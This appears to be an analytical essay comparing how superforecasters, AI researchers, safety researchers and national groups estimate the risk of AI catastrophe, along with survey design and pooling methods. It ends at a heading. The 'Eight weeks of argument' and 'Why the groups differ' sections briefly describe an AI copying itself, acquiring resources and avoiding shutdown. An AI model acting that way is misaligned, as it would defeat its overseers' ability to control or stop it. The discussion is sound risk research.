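Dividing the second row by the first suggests that both groups expected roughly a fifth or a quarter of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, though the ratio of two medians need not match what any one person believed. The groups disagreed mainly about how likely AI was to kill hundreds of millions of people.

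Specialists also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear war and pandemics, but the gap was much wider for AI. The median superforecaster thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe.

The tournament gave each side plenty of chances to persuade the other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. That is odd if everyone was reasoning well. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same prior and update it by Bayes' rule can't go on disagreeing once their current probabilities are common knowledge between them. Lasting disagreement therefore means that the priors differed or that somebody was not updating by Bayes' rule.

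Karger and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

The pattern also fits the more charitable explanation that these forecasters expect AI to become dangerous only when it greatly exceeds human abilities. They would then give unremarkable forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. Their overestimates of other people's worry are harder to excuse, but do not necessarily mean that they are wrong about AI.

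Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a few months of discussion that also covered a dozen other topics could not make up for this. About half the specialists also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The Institute designed its next study partly to test this complaint.

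### Eight weeks of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about that risk. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them, and the organisers expected all 11 to give a probability above 10%. Because the organisers chose the groups for their disagreement, the gap between them does not show how far professions differ in general.

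The method was adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the participants argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person summarised the other's position. The sceptics read a set of texts on AI risk first, and most of them questioned outside experts in three seminars. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

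The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stayed below one million or annual world output stayed below $1 trillion.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

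At the end of the elicitation, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

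Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the result. They then looked for cruxes, which are questions that can be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions that people worked on for about an hour.

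A good crux has a reasonable chance of resolving either way and a large effect on the estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the strength of the better cruxes with a sceptic whose initial estimate is 1%. A discovery that she considers 20% likely would raise her estimate to 3.37%, and its absence would lower it to 0.41%. The average of these two results, weighted by their probabilities, must equal her initial 1%, because she can't expect in advance to be persuaded in a particular direction.

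One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, while its absence would reassure the concerned group, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. Yet for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Questions about near-term economic effects and most measures of AI capability were expected to narrow it even less.

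The questions most likely to change the concerned participants' minds were mostly about alignment research, whereas the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and harmful attempts by AI to gain power. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this mostly reflects trust in those peers' reasoning, though it could also be social pressure. The AI incidents of summer 2026, such as the Hugging Face breach, are closer to the evidence the sceptics wanted than anything available in 2023, so it would be well worth asking the same 22 people again.

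The two groups disagreed less about risk over a longer period. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40% to at least one of several very bad outcomes: extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in human well-being. This question changed both the outcomes and the period, so it is unclear how much each change narrowed the gap. The groups also gave similar forecasts of AI's abilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

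Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, however, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

The groups' disagreement had little to do with whether a few people would survive in remote places. The more worried group still gave a median of 32%, and the sceptics 1%, for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would surpass people in every relevant field, how often it would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. But many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

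### What AI researchers answered in 2023

Superforecasters and safety researchers are small, unusual groups. The 2023 survey of 2,778 conference authors is still the usual source for what ordinary AI researchers think, but it is now dated. Its respondents answered that October, about seven months after GPT-4 came out.

Grace and colleagues asked about extinction in several ways. They asked everyone the last question below and randomly chose which of the first three each person saw.

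| Event | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The first event, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming AI that beats human workers at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

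The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. A newspaper could truthfully report either the median of 5% or the mean of 16%, but neither figure describes a view that most researchers shared. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of them gave at least 10%.

The estimates in the second row are logically inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could destroy or disempower humanity, yet its median estimate is twice that of the broader outcome. The means differ by 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the random draw is unlikely to explain the difference. The likely cause is the effect Tversky and Koehler described, since the question names a specific route to the outcome.

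Other questions were even more sensitive to wording. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but it didn't give the same chance of AI being able to take over every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. People who were asked for the year in which human-level AI would reach a 50% chance put it 17 years away. Others were asked for probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years.

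The most extreme case comes from a separate test by the team that ran the 2022 tournament. Some college graduates saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were lower than those of other graduates by a factor of nearly a million.

In its reply to critics, AI Impacts points out that only one study has found this effect. It also argues that someone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent, but felt they had to enter a whole number, would choose 0 or 1, not 5. That seems right about rounding, but it doesn't address people who use 5% loosely to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", which may be common among researchers who had barely considered the question before.

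Researchers in academia and industry both gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, and 5% for an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI. Industry researchers gave a slightly higher median for an extremely good outcome, 12.75% compared with 10% in academia. "Industry" here covers anyone at a company who publishes at the main conferences, most of whom probably do not build the most advanced models.

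Estimates varied more with how much people had thought about the subject than with where they worked. The median was 9% among those who had given it "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought and 5% among those who had given it little or very little. The figures for extremely bad outcomes are less reliable. One table in the paper's appendix shows that 71% of the group that had thought more about the subject put the probability of such outcomes above 10%, but another gives that group's median as 5%, which is impossible if both tables describe the same people.

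AI Impacts ran another wave of the survey in 2024. At the end of October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

### Why only 3% name extinction as their main worry

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked respondents to answer the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, rather than to estimate a probability. A team member read the 3,718 answers and assigned each to up to three of 51 categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%.

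O'Donovan and colleagues present this finding as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in the media and in policy. It may well correct the impression that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it does not contradict a median estimate of 5%, because the two surveys measure different things.

A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may reasonably name misinformation as her main worry, since she is certain that AI is already spreading it. She then counts towards both results. Another researcher might put extinction at 0.5% and still worry about it most because of what is at stake.

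Both attitudes appear in the 2023 survey's sample. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next 30 years. False information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion at 79%. Researchers from the same pool gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment.

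The 3.4% also depends on how the UCL team defined its categories, so it doesn't by itself show how many researchers worry most about some AI catastrophe. The team put alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) in separate categories. Adding these to the 3.4% for existential risk gives 12%, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. A fear that terrorists will use AI to start a pandemic would probably have counted as malicious use.

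Employer again made little difference. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same share of researchers in academia and industry named existential risk. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to worry about hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and to think that the public worries too much. Fear of extinction was more strongly associated with expectations about the technology than with employer. About 5% of those who considered artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not.

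### Objections to asking about extinction

Some researchers whom AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey objected to the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. He thought many took the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that some made respondents assume that human-level AI would one day exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

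The assumption that human-level AI will exist matters for the question that contains it. If a researcher thinks such AI has a 60% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome if it does, her overall estimate of such an outcome from human-level AI is 3%. A headline that reported the 5% without the condition would overstate her estimate. But the three questions that mention only extinction and disempowerment do not require the assumption, and their medians were no lower.

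Van Erven's complaint is hard to address, since naming a mechanism seems to have raised the answers in the second row of the table. A better remedy would be to ask about several mechanisms and the total together, as with the steps of a cyberattack.

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL have a more basic objection. They doubt that researchers have special knowledge of the future, and argue that asking researchers for forecasts hides both their uncertainty and their other ways of thinking about risk. Dietterich made the related point that few respondents were doing a careful risk analysis and that nobody asked them to back up their numbers.

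Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers consider extinction a real possibility, because people had often claimed that none did. In a later reply to critics, she added that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms before the survey mentioned extinction, and that policy rests on guesses anyway. She also conceded that the forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, and that nobody can tell how much of the 5% concerns literal extinction, because the question's wording joins it to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

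Her defence supports the claim that many AI researchers take the possibility seriously, but it does not justify treating 5% as a good estimate of the risk, as many news reports did.

### More recent groups

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom it surveys. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

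The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes how it asked about a catastrophe in two imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The threshold was again the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, so the medians can stand beside those from 2022:

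| AI catastrophe by | LEAP experts, slow progress | LEAP experts, rapid progress | Tournament AI specialists, 2022 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5% | 0.73% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 12% | 2.13% |

The LEAP experts' risk estimates for 2100 were close to those of the 2022 superforecasters if AI progress is slow, and slightly below those of the 2022 specialists even if it is rapid. AI advanced faster than most people expected between the two studies, so it would be surprising if experts as a whole had become less worried. The studies more likely recruited different sorts of expert, though better policies could also have reassured some people.

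Combining LEAP's two columns into one estimate would require the probability of each scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the first results, stated that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. A reader objected that this misreported the responses, and the Institute later corrected the statement because of how the survey had framed the question.

LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62%, and the public 35%. So superforecasters do not dismiss AI harm in general, and their disagreement with specialists in 2022 was about very large harms. The published summary of LEAP's catastrophe question gives medians for experts only, so it does not show whether that gap has lasted.

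People who work on AI safety give far higher figures. In February 2026, 59 people at a gathering of AI safety leaders, all of whom had agreed to share their answers, gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. This median is five times the 2023 survey's median for nearly the same event, and close to the 20% at which the concerned group in Rosenberg and colleagues' study finished.

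Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the typical member of another worried group as a junior AI professional. Three-quarters of this group gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, while 38% of researchers in the 2023 survey gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. The group's median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research in 2025 were mostly accurate, so their alarm did not come from wildly exaggerated expectations about the following year.

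### Why the groups differ

Selection must explain much of these gaps. People who aren't worried about AI seldom go into AI safety, so a poll of the field's leaders would produce high estimates even if their work had taught them nothing about the risk. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The specialists' figure is high for a group meant to represent expertise in general, and dropouts may have made the remaining specialists even more unusual.

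Superforecasters are also a selected group. They earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about a year, where the safest guess is often that little will change. Such tournaments reward people who distrust dramatic predictions. Whether that distrust makes their forecasts about AI better or worse depends on whether AI resembles the subjects of those tournaments.

Differences in knowledge are a second possible explanation, though they explain some groups' estimates better than others'. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and avoid shutdown. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least worried. Some AI researchers might therefore give lower estimates because they don't know the arguments, but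 people who find a danger implausible also have little reason to read about it. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that gave the arguments to a random half of a sample.

Superforecasters received something close to that treatment, but without random assignment. After a median of 80 hours of reading and debate, the sceptics' median estimate had risen by 0.02 percentage points. Lack of exposure to the case for worry therefore does not explain their low estimates.

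There is little evidence that financial incentives affect people's estimates. If salaries influenced answers, industry researchers should differ from academics, but the 2023 and 2024 surveys found nearly identical results on extinction. Amodei, who runs one of the leading AI companies, has named a higher figure than most academics would, while LeCun, who also runs an AI company, is among the least worried people in the field. This doesn't rule out bias among staff at the few companies that build the most advanced models, because neither survey reported their answers separately.

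Nobody can reward a forecaster for correctly predicting human extinction, because there would be no survivors. An estimate of 0.1% will look sensible if humanity survives, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to criticize the forecaster. High estimates carry more reputational risk, at least outside groups where they are the norm. These incentives might lower superforecasters' estimates and raise those of safety researchers, but no study has measured by how much.

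Rosenberg and colleagues' study best supports the remaining explanation, which is that the groups hold different prior beliefs. Its sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while its concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Both observations fairly summarise part of history, but they lead to very different priors, and the evidence so far is too weak to make the two groups' views converge.

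For a sceptic to move from 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%, her odds must rise from about 1 to 832 to 1 to 4, or roughly 208 times. In Rosenberg and colleagues' illustration, a discovery moves a sceptic from 1% to 3.37%, which multiplies the odds by about 3.5. She would need four or five independent discoveries of that strength, all raising her estimate.

Faster progress alone would not be enough either. LEAP's experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 would be about five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. Even if the sceptics' 0.12% estimate was based on slow progress, multiplying it by five would raise it to only 0.6%.

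Organisers could reveal these starting points by asking each expert which past events she considers comparable, and what probability of AI catastrophe she would give based on those events alone. If two experts' probabilities already differed by a factor of a hundred, they would know that spending another month on the latest model evaluations was unlikely to help them agree.

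## How estimates differ by country

If different starting points keep professions from agreeing, they might also keep countries from agreeing. There is little direct evidence. Surveys of conference authors have grouped researchers by the region where they earned their first degree, and a few sources describe opinion inside China.

### Forecasts by region of first degree

The widest regional gap is in timing. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave this a 50% chance of happening within 30 years, while those with undergraduate degrees from North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years).

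After adjusting for sex, citations, seniority and question format, North American graduates' forecasts were still about 2.9 times as far in the future as Asian graduates' forecasts, and European graduates' were about 1.7 times as far.

Grace and colleagues also asked when AI could take over particular jobs. These are the median answers, in years from 2016:

| Occupation | Asia | Europe | North America |
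|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| Every occupation | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

Asian and North American graduates almost agreed about truck drivers, and European graduates expected AI to replace AI researchers soonest. The Asian graduates' forecasts are inconsistent, because they have AI taking over every occupation five years before it takes over AI research, which is itself an occupation. Only 97 people from all regions answered the question about every occupation, so some of these figures rest on a few dozen answers. Wording mattered more than region. Asian graduates forecast 30 years for every task but 104 for every occupation, a difference of 74 years, compared with 44 years between Asia and North America.

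Later surveys make the regional effect look less certain. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analysed forecasts from 296 researchers in a survey begun in 2019. When the analysis included only personal characteristics, Asian graduates' forecasts were 49% shorter than North American graduates'. When it also included question format, that was the only significant predictor. In the 2023 survey, Asian graduates expected human-level AI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined, a large gap given that the overall forecast was only 24 years away. The 2016 survey used a different comparison group, so the two figures do not establish that the gap has shrunk.

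### Good and bad outcomes in 2023

An early date for human-level AI does not necessarily mean a high risk, although it leaves less time to prepare. The 2023 survey is more useful here because it has regional figures for the risk itself. Researchers who graduated in Asia gave a median probability of 10% for human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who graduated in North America or Europe.

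Grace and colleagues also asked people to assume that human-level AI will exist and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The regional medians were:

| Outcome for humanity | Asia | North America | Other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

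Asian graduates look twice as worried as the others on one question and slightly more hopeful on the other. This may be partly because medians are a crude measure when people answer in round numbers. Suppose 51 researchers say 5% and 50 say 10%. The median is 5%, but it doubles if one person switches from 5% to 10%.

In the 2023 sample, 41% to 51% of all respondents gave at least 10% on the extinction questions, so a small difference in that share could determine whether a group's median reached 10%. The median of 10% among Asian graduates means that at least half of them gave 10% or more, a share that may be only slightly higher than elsewhere. The regional comparison has no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to chance. Grace and colleagues emphasise the similarity between regions, which they take as evidence that most AI researchers see a real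 risk.

### Opinion inside China

Reports from inside China suggest the opposite. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI might improve itself at a runaway pace. Interviewees who knew Chinese research circles described widespread scepticism. A professor from China said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, thought runaway self-improvement was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies cared mainly about profitable applications. Interviewees described similar doubts in Germany and the United Kingdom.

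Field and colleagues call these international comparisons speculative. The comparisons rest on what a few people said about others, and most Weibo users are not AI researchers. The professor, who predicted that companies would try to remove humans from AI research "by all means", apparently did not share the scepticism. Academics in the study were also generally more sceptical than staff at the leading companies, which are all American-owned, so a contrast between Silicon Valley and a Chinese or German university is partly a contrast between companies and universities. And someone who doubts that AI will improve itself explosively may still expect terrorists to misuse it.

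Some prominent Chinese researchers are openly worried about AI risk. According to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Yi Zeng signed both the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction. Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also runs the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing. When the centre asked a Chinese sample about a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, only 27% supported it, so Zeng's views are a poor guide to average opinion.

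The most detailed survey covers students. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, questioned 1,028 people at Tsinghua and Peking universities, China's two leading universities, in April 2024. They compared the answers with American polls on similar questions:

| View | Chinese students | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% | 35% |
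| Support a six-month pause on large AI systems | 35% | 51–61% |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% | 44% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than people | 50% | 67% |
| Worry little or not at all about AI in daily life | 49% | 72% |

The students were more optimistic than the Americans about AI in general and less worried about extinction, but more worried about AI's effects on their own lives. They ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, as did American adults in a near-identical poll. But when Corvino and Li asked the students which AI risk concerned them most, existential risk received the second-most first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

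The table also compares some of China's most selective students with the general American public, using American polls that were mostly about a year older. A sample of students at Stanford and MIT would have been a better match. Corvino and Li did not ask for a probability of catastrophe, so their results can't be compared with the 10% and 5% figures from the 2023 survey.

Chinese AI specialists also differ among themselves. In another survey by Zeng's centre, which Corvino and Li summarise, 76% of students and scholars in AI-related fields thought "strong AI" was achievable. Most believed it could not arrive before 2050, and about 90% expected it only after 2120. The Chinese graduates in the 2016 survey gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2044. The definitions differ, since the centre's term also covered superintelligence. On these figures, though, the estimates of the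 two Chinese groups were further apart than those of the Chinese and American graduates.

Most other countries have very few respondents in these surveys. The category "Asia" combines Japan and India with China, and in 2016 Grace and colleagues had so few respondents from Africa, the Middle East, South America and Oceania that they grouped them as "other regions" in the main comparison. O'Donovan and colleagues had 714 respondents working in 47 low- and middle-income countries, but 60% of these were in China or India, leaving an average of about six for each of the other 45 countries. They found no substantial difference between researchers in the United Kingdom and the rest on any major issue.

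### How much nationality explains

The regional gap in the 2023 extinction estimates is small compared with the disagreement among researchers as a whole. The regional medians differ by 5 percentage points, while the middle 90% of answers to the main extinction question ranged from 0% to 70%. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, was 23 points.

Even if the averages for Asian and North American graduates also differed by 5 points, knowing where a researcher studied would tell us very little about what that researcher believes. If the two groups were equally large, region would account for about 1% of the variation in their answers (2.5²/23²). If we picked one graduate from each region at random, the Asian graduate would give the higher estimate about 56% of the time. The 56% figure is only a rough guide, because it assumes a bell-shaped spread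 and the real answers are lopsided.

Naming loss of control in the extinction question raised the 2023 median by 5 points, the same as the difference between continents. Profession mattered more. In the 2022 tournament, specialists' and superforecasters' medians differed eightfold. Self-selection can matter even more, and probably did among the Harvard audience.

A small gap between countries can still matter to governments. If one country's experts really put the risk at 10% and another's put it at 5%, the first government has reason to expect twice the loss, even if experts within each country disagree widely. So it is worth finding out whether the gap is real.

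### What could create or hide a gap

The author surveys group respondents by the region where they studied, which many have since left. A researcher who studied in China and now works at a Californian university reads the same news and hears the same arguments as her American colleagues, so the surveys could understate national differences. But people who emigrate to work on AI may be unusually convinced that it will be powerful, which could create a difference that does not exist among researchers who stayed.

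English-only surveys cause a similar problem because they reach the Chinese researchers most exposed to Western debates. In Field's 2025 survey, respondents who were unfamiliar with AI safety tended to be less concerned, so a gap between the countries might reflect what researchers have read more than their nationality.

Translating the questionnaire can change what its questions mean. The usual Chinese word for "catastrophe", 灾难, also covers much smaller disasters, so a Chinese respondent may picture a bad flood where an American pictures the end of civilisation. "Control" is harder to translate because Chinese technology policy often calls for systems that are 安全可控, or "secure and controllable", which can mean free from dependence on foreign suppliers. An expert asked about losing control of AI might therefore think of an American company cutting off access. Corvino and Li had a similar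 but milder problem with "transformative AI", which they had to translate as "frontier AI". Numerical thresholds, such as a million deaths, translate much better.

People in different countries may also assign probabilities differently. In 1989, J. Frank Yates and colleagues found that Chinese participants were more overconfident on general-knowledge questions than American or Japanese participants. Overconfident people choose probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, so overconfidence could either lower or raise an estimate of catastrophe risk. The difference between Chinese and Japanese participants is another reason not to treat "Asia" as one group.

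Some experts may not feel free to say what they think. Corvino and Li's survey was anonymous, but to be paid, students had to submit their IDs for WeChat, a Chinese messaging service that the state can monitor. Of the students, 85% wanted the government to regulate AI, and 61% disagreed that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Both answers match official policy, and the survey cannot show whether students gave them for that reason. The answers may also be sincere, since American polls have found between 55% and 82% in favour of regulation.

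The date of a survey matters too, because opinion about AI changes quickly. In 2023, 35% of the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions and samples differ, but someone comparing one country in 2023 with another in 2026 could easily mistake a change over time for a national difference.

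### Measuring a true national difference

A survey that could settle the matter would have to be large. With a standard deviation of 23 points, the number of researchers needed from each country to detect a true difference of 5 points between two national averages is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 23² / 5² ≈ 332.

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Detecting a difference of 2 points would require about 2,070 people per country.

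The formula assumes that people answer independently, but colleagues in the same laboratory tend to think alike. If ten people answered from each laboratory and answers within a laboratory had a correlation of 0.05, the number of respondents needed in each country would rise by 45%, from 332 to about 480. At the 15% response rate of the 2023 survey, organisers would have to invite about 3,200 researchers in each country. If only 5% finished the questionnaire, as in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, they would have to invite about 9,600.

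Existing samples are far too small. Even if all 91 North American and 17 Asian experts in Saeri and colleagues' regional table had answered the same question, and their answers were as spread out as in the 2023 survey, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 12 points. AI Impacts has now published the 2024 wave of the author survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Combining it with the 2023 wave would enlarge the regional groups, but the combined sample would still include only authors at the main AI venues.

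Organisers would need to choose respondents by the same rule in every country. In China, that means drawing names from Chinese-language journals and company and state laboratories, as well as international conferences. A local institution that researchers trust should send the invitations, and all the surveys should run in the same weeks.

Random assignment could separate some of the explanations for differences between countries. Organisers could give half of the bilingual respondents the Chinese version and half the English one, and the difference between the halves would measure the effect of translation. They could also give half of each national sample a link that needs no account and offers no payment. If people who used that link gave higher estimates than the rest of the sample in one country but not in the other, fear of being identified would be a likely reason. A few seed questions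 would show whether experts in one country use extreme probabilities more readily.

Researchers who have moved between countries offer a partial test of whether surroundings or upbringing matters more. Surroundings probably matter more if Chinese graduates in the United States answer like their American colleagues, and upbringing probably does if they answer like researchers in China. Neither result would be conclusive, because people choose whether to emigrate.

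Publishing the anonymised answers would let analysts in each country repeat the calculations. They can already do this for the 2023 survey, because *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives access to all the anonymised responses. Some countries have too few AI researchers to supply hundreds of answers. Organisers there could invite everyone who qualifies and report their answers without claiming a precise comparison with other countries.

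A joint panel is far too small to measure national opinion. Suppose 20 American and 20 Chinese experts took part, and the Americans' estimates averaged 14% and the Chinese experts' 6%. With estimates as spread out as in the 2023 survey, a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time, even if the two countries' experts as a whole held identical views.

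## Combining the estimates, or leaving them apart

A joint panel is too small to measure national opinion, but its organisers still have to report the experts' answers. To give a single figure, they need a rule for combining them. When the estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, the choice of rule can affect that figure more than any argument the experts made.

A hypothetical panel makes the rules easy to compare. All 30 experts from country A put the probability of an AI catastrophe within some agreed period at 0.1%, and all 10 from country B put it at 10%. Real estimates would vary within each country. Suppose the two governments have promised to tighten their controls on AI if the combined estimate exceeds 1%.

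### Three rules and a limit of 1%

The linear pool, which performance weighting also uses, is a weighted average:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where p₁ is the first expert's probability, w₁ is her weight, and the weights add up to one. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes it as typically the method of choice. If all 40 experts have equal weight, the result is (30 × 0.1% + 10 × 10%) / 40, or about 2.6%.

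The logarithmic pool averages ratios instead. For a yes-or-no event, the analyst turns each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p), and takes their weighted geometric mean:

o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ.

Country A's experts give odds of 1 to 999 and country B's give 1 to 9. With three quarters of the weight on A, the combined odds are 1 to 999^0.75 × 9^0.25, or about 1 to 308, a probability of 0.32%. For a question with several possible outcomes, the analyst takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome, then divides each mean by their total so that the results add up to one.

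The median is the middle answer, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of experts is even. Here the 20th and 21st answers are both 0.1%, so the median is 0.1%.

Weighting every expert equally gives country A three times the influence of country B merely because the organisers recruited three times as many people there. An alternative is to weight the countries equally, so that each gets half the total weight.

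| Rule | One expert, one vote | One country, one vote |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.6% (above the limit) | 5.05% (above) |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.32% (below) | 1.04% (just above) |
| Median | 0.1% (below) | Anything from 0.1% to 10%; the midpoint is 5.05% |

The governments could therefore either have to act or be free not to, based on the same 40 answers. The 1.04% is especially sensitive to small changes in those answers. It would have been 0.99% if country A's experts had said 0.09% instead of 0.1%.

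The rules also differ in how many worried experts it takes to push the combined estimate above 1%. With 30 experts from country A and one vote each, it takes four experts from country B under the linear pool, 29 under the logarithmic pool and 30 under the median. A government that mainly fears a missed warning would prefer the linear pool, and one that mainly fears a false alarm would prefer either of the others. Once both governments can guess what their experts will say, each can argue for a formula based on the result it wants.

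The problem also arises with real survey data. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer to the main extinction question, which is a linear pool with equal weights, was about three times the median. Some researchers also answered 0%, and a single zero normally reduces a logarithmic pool to 0%.

### Extreme answers and the zero veto

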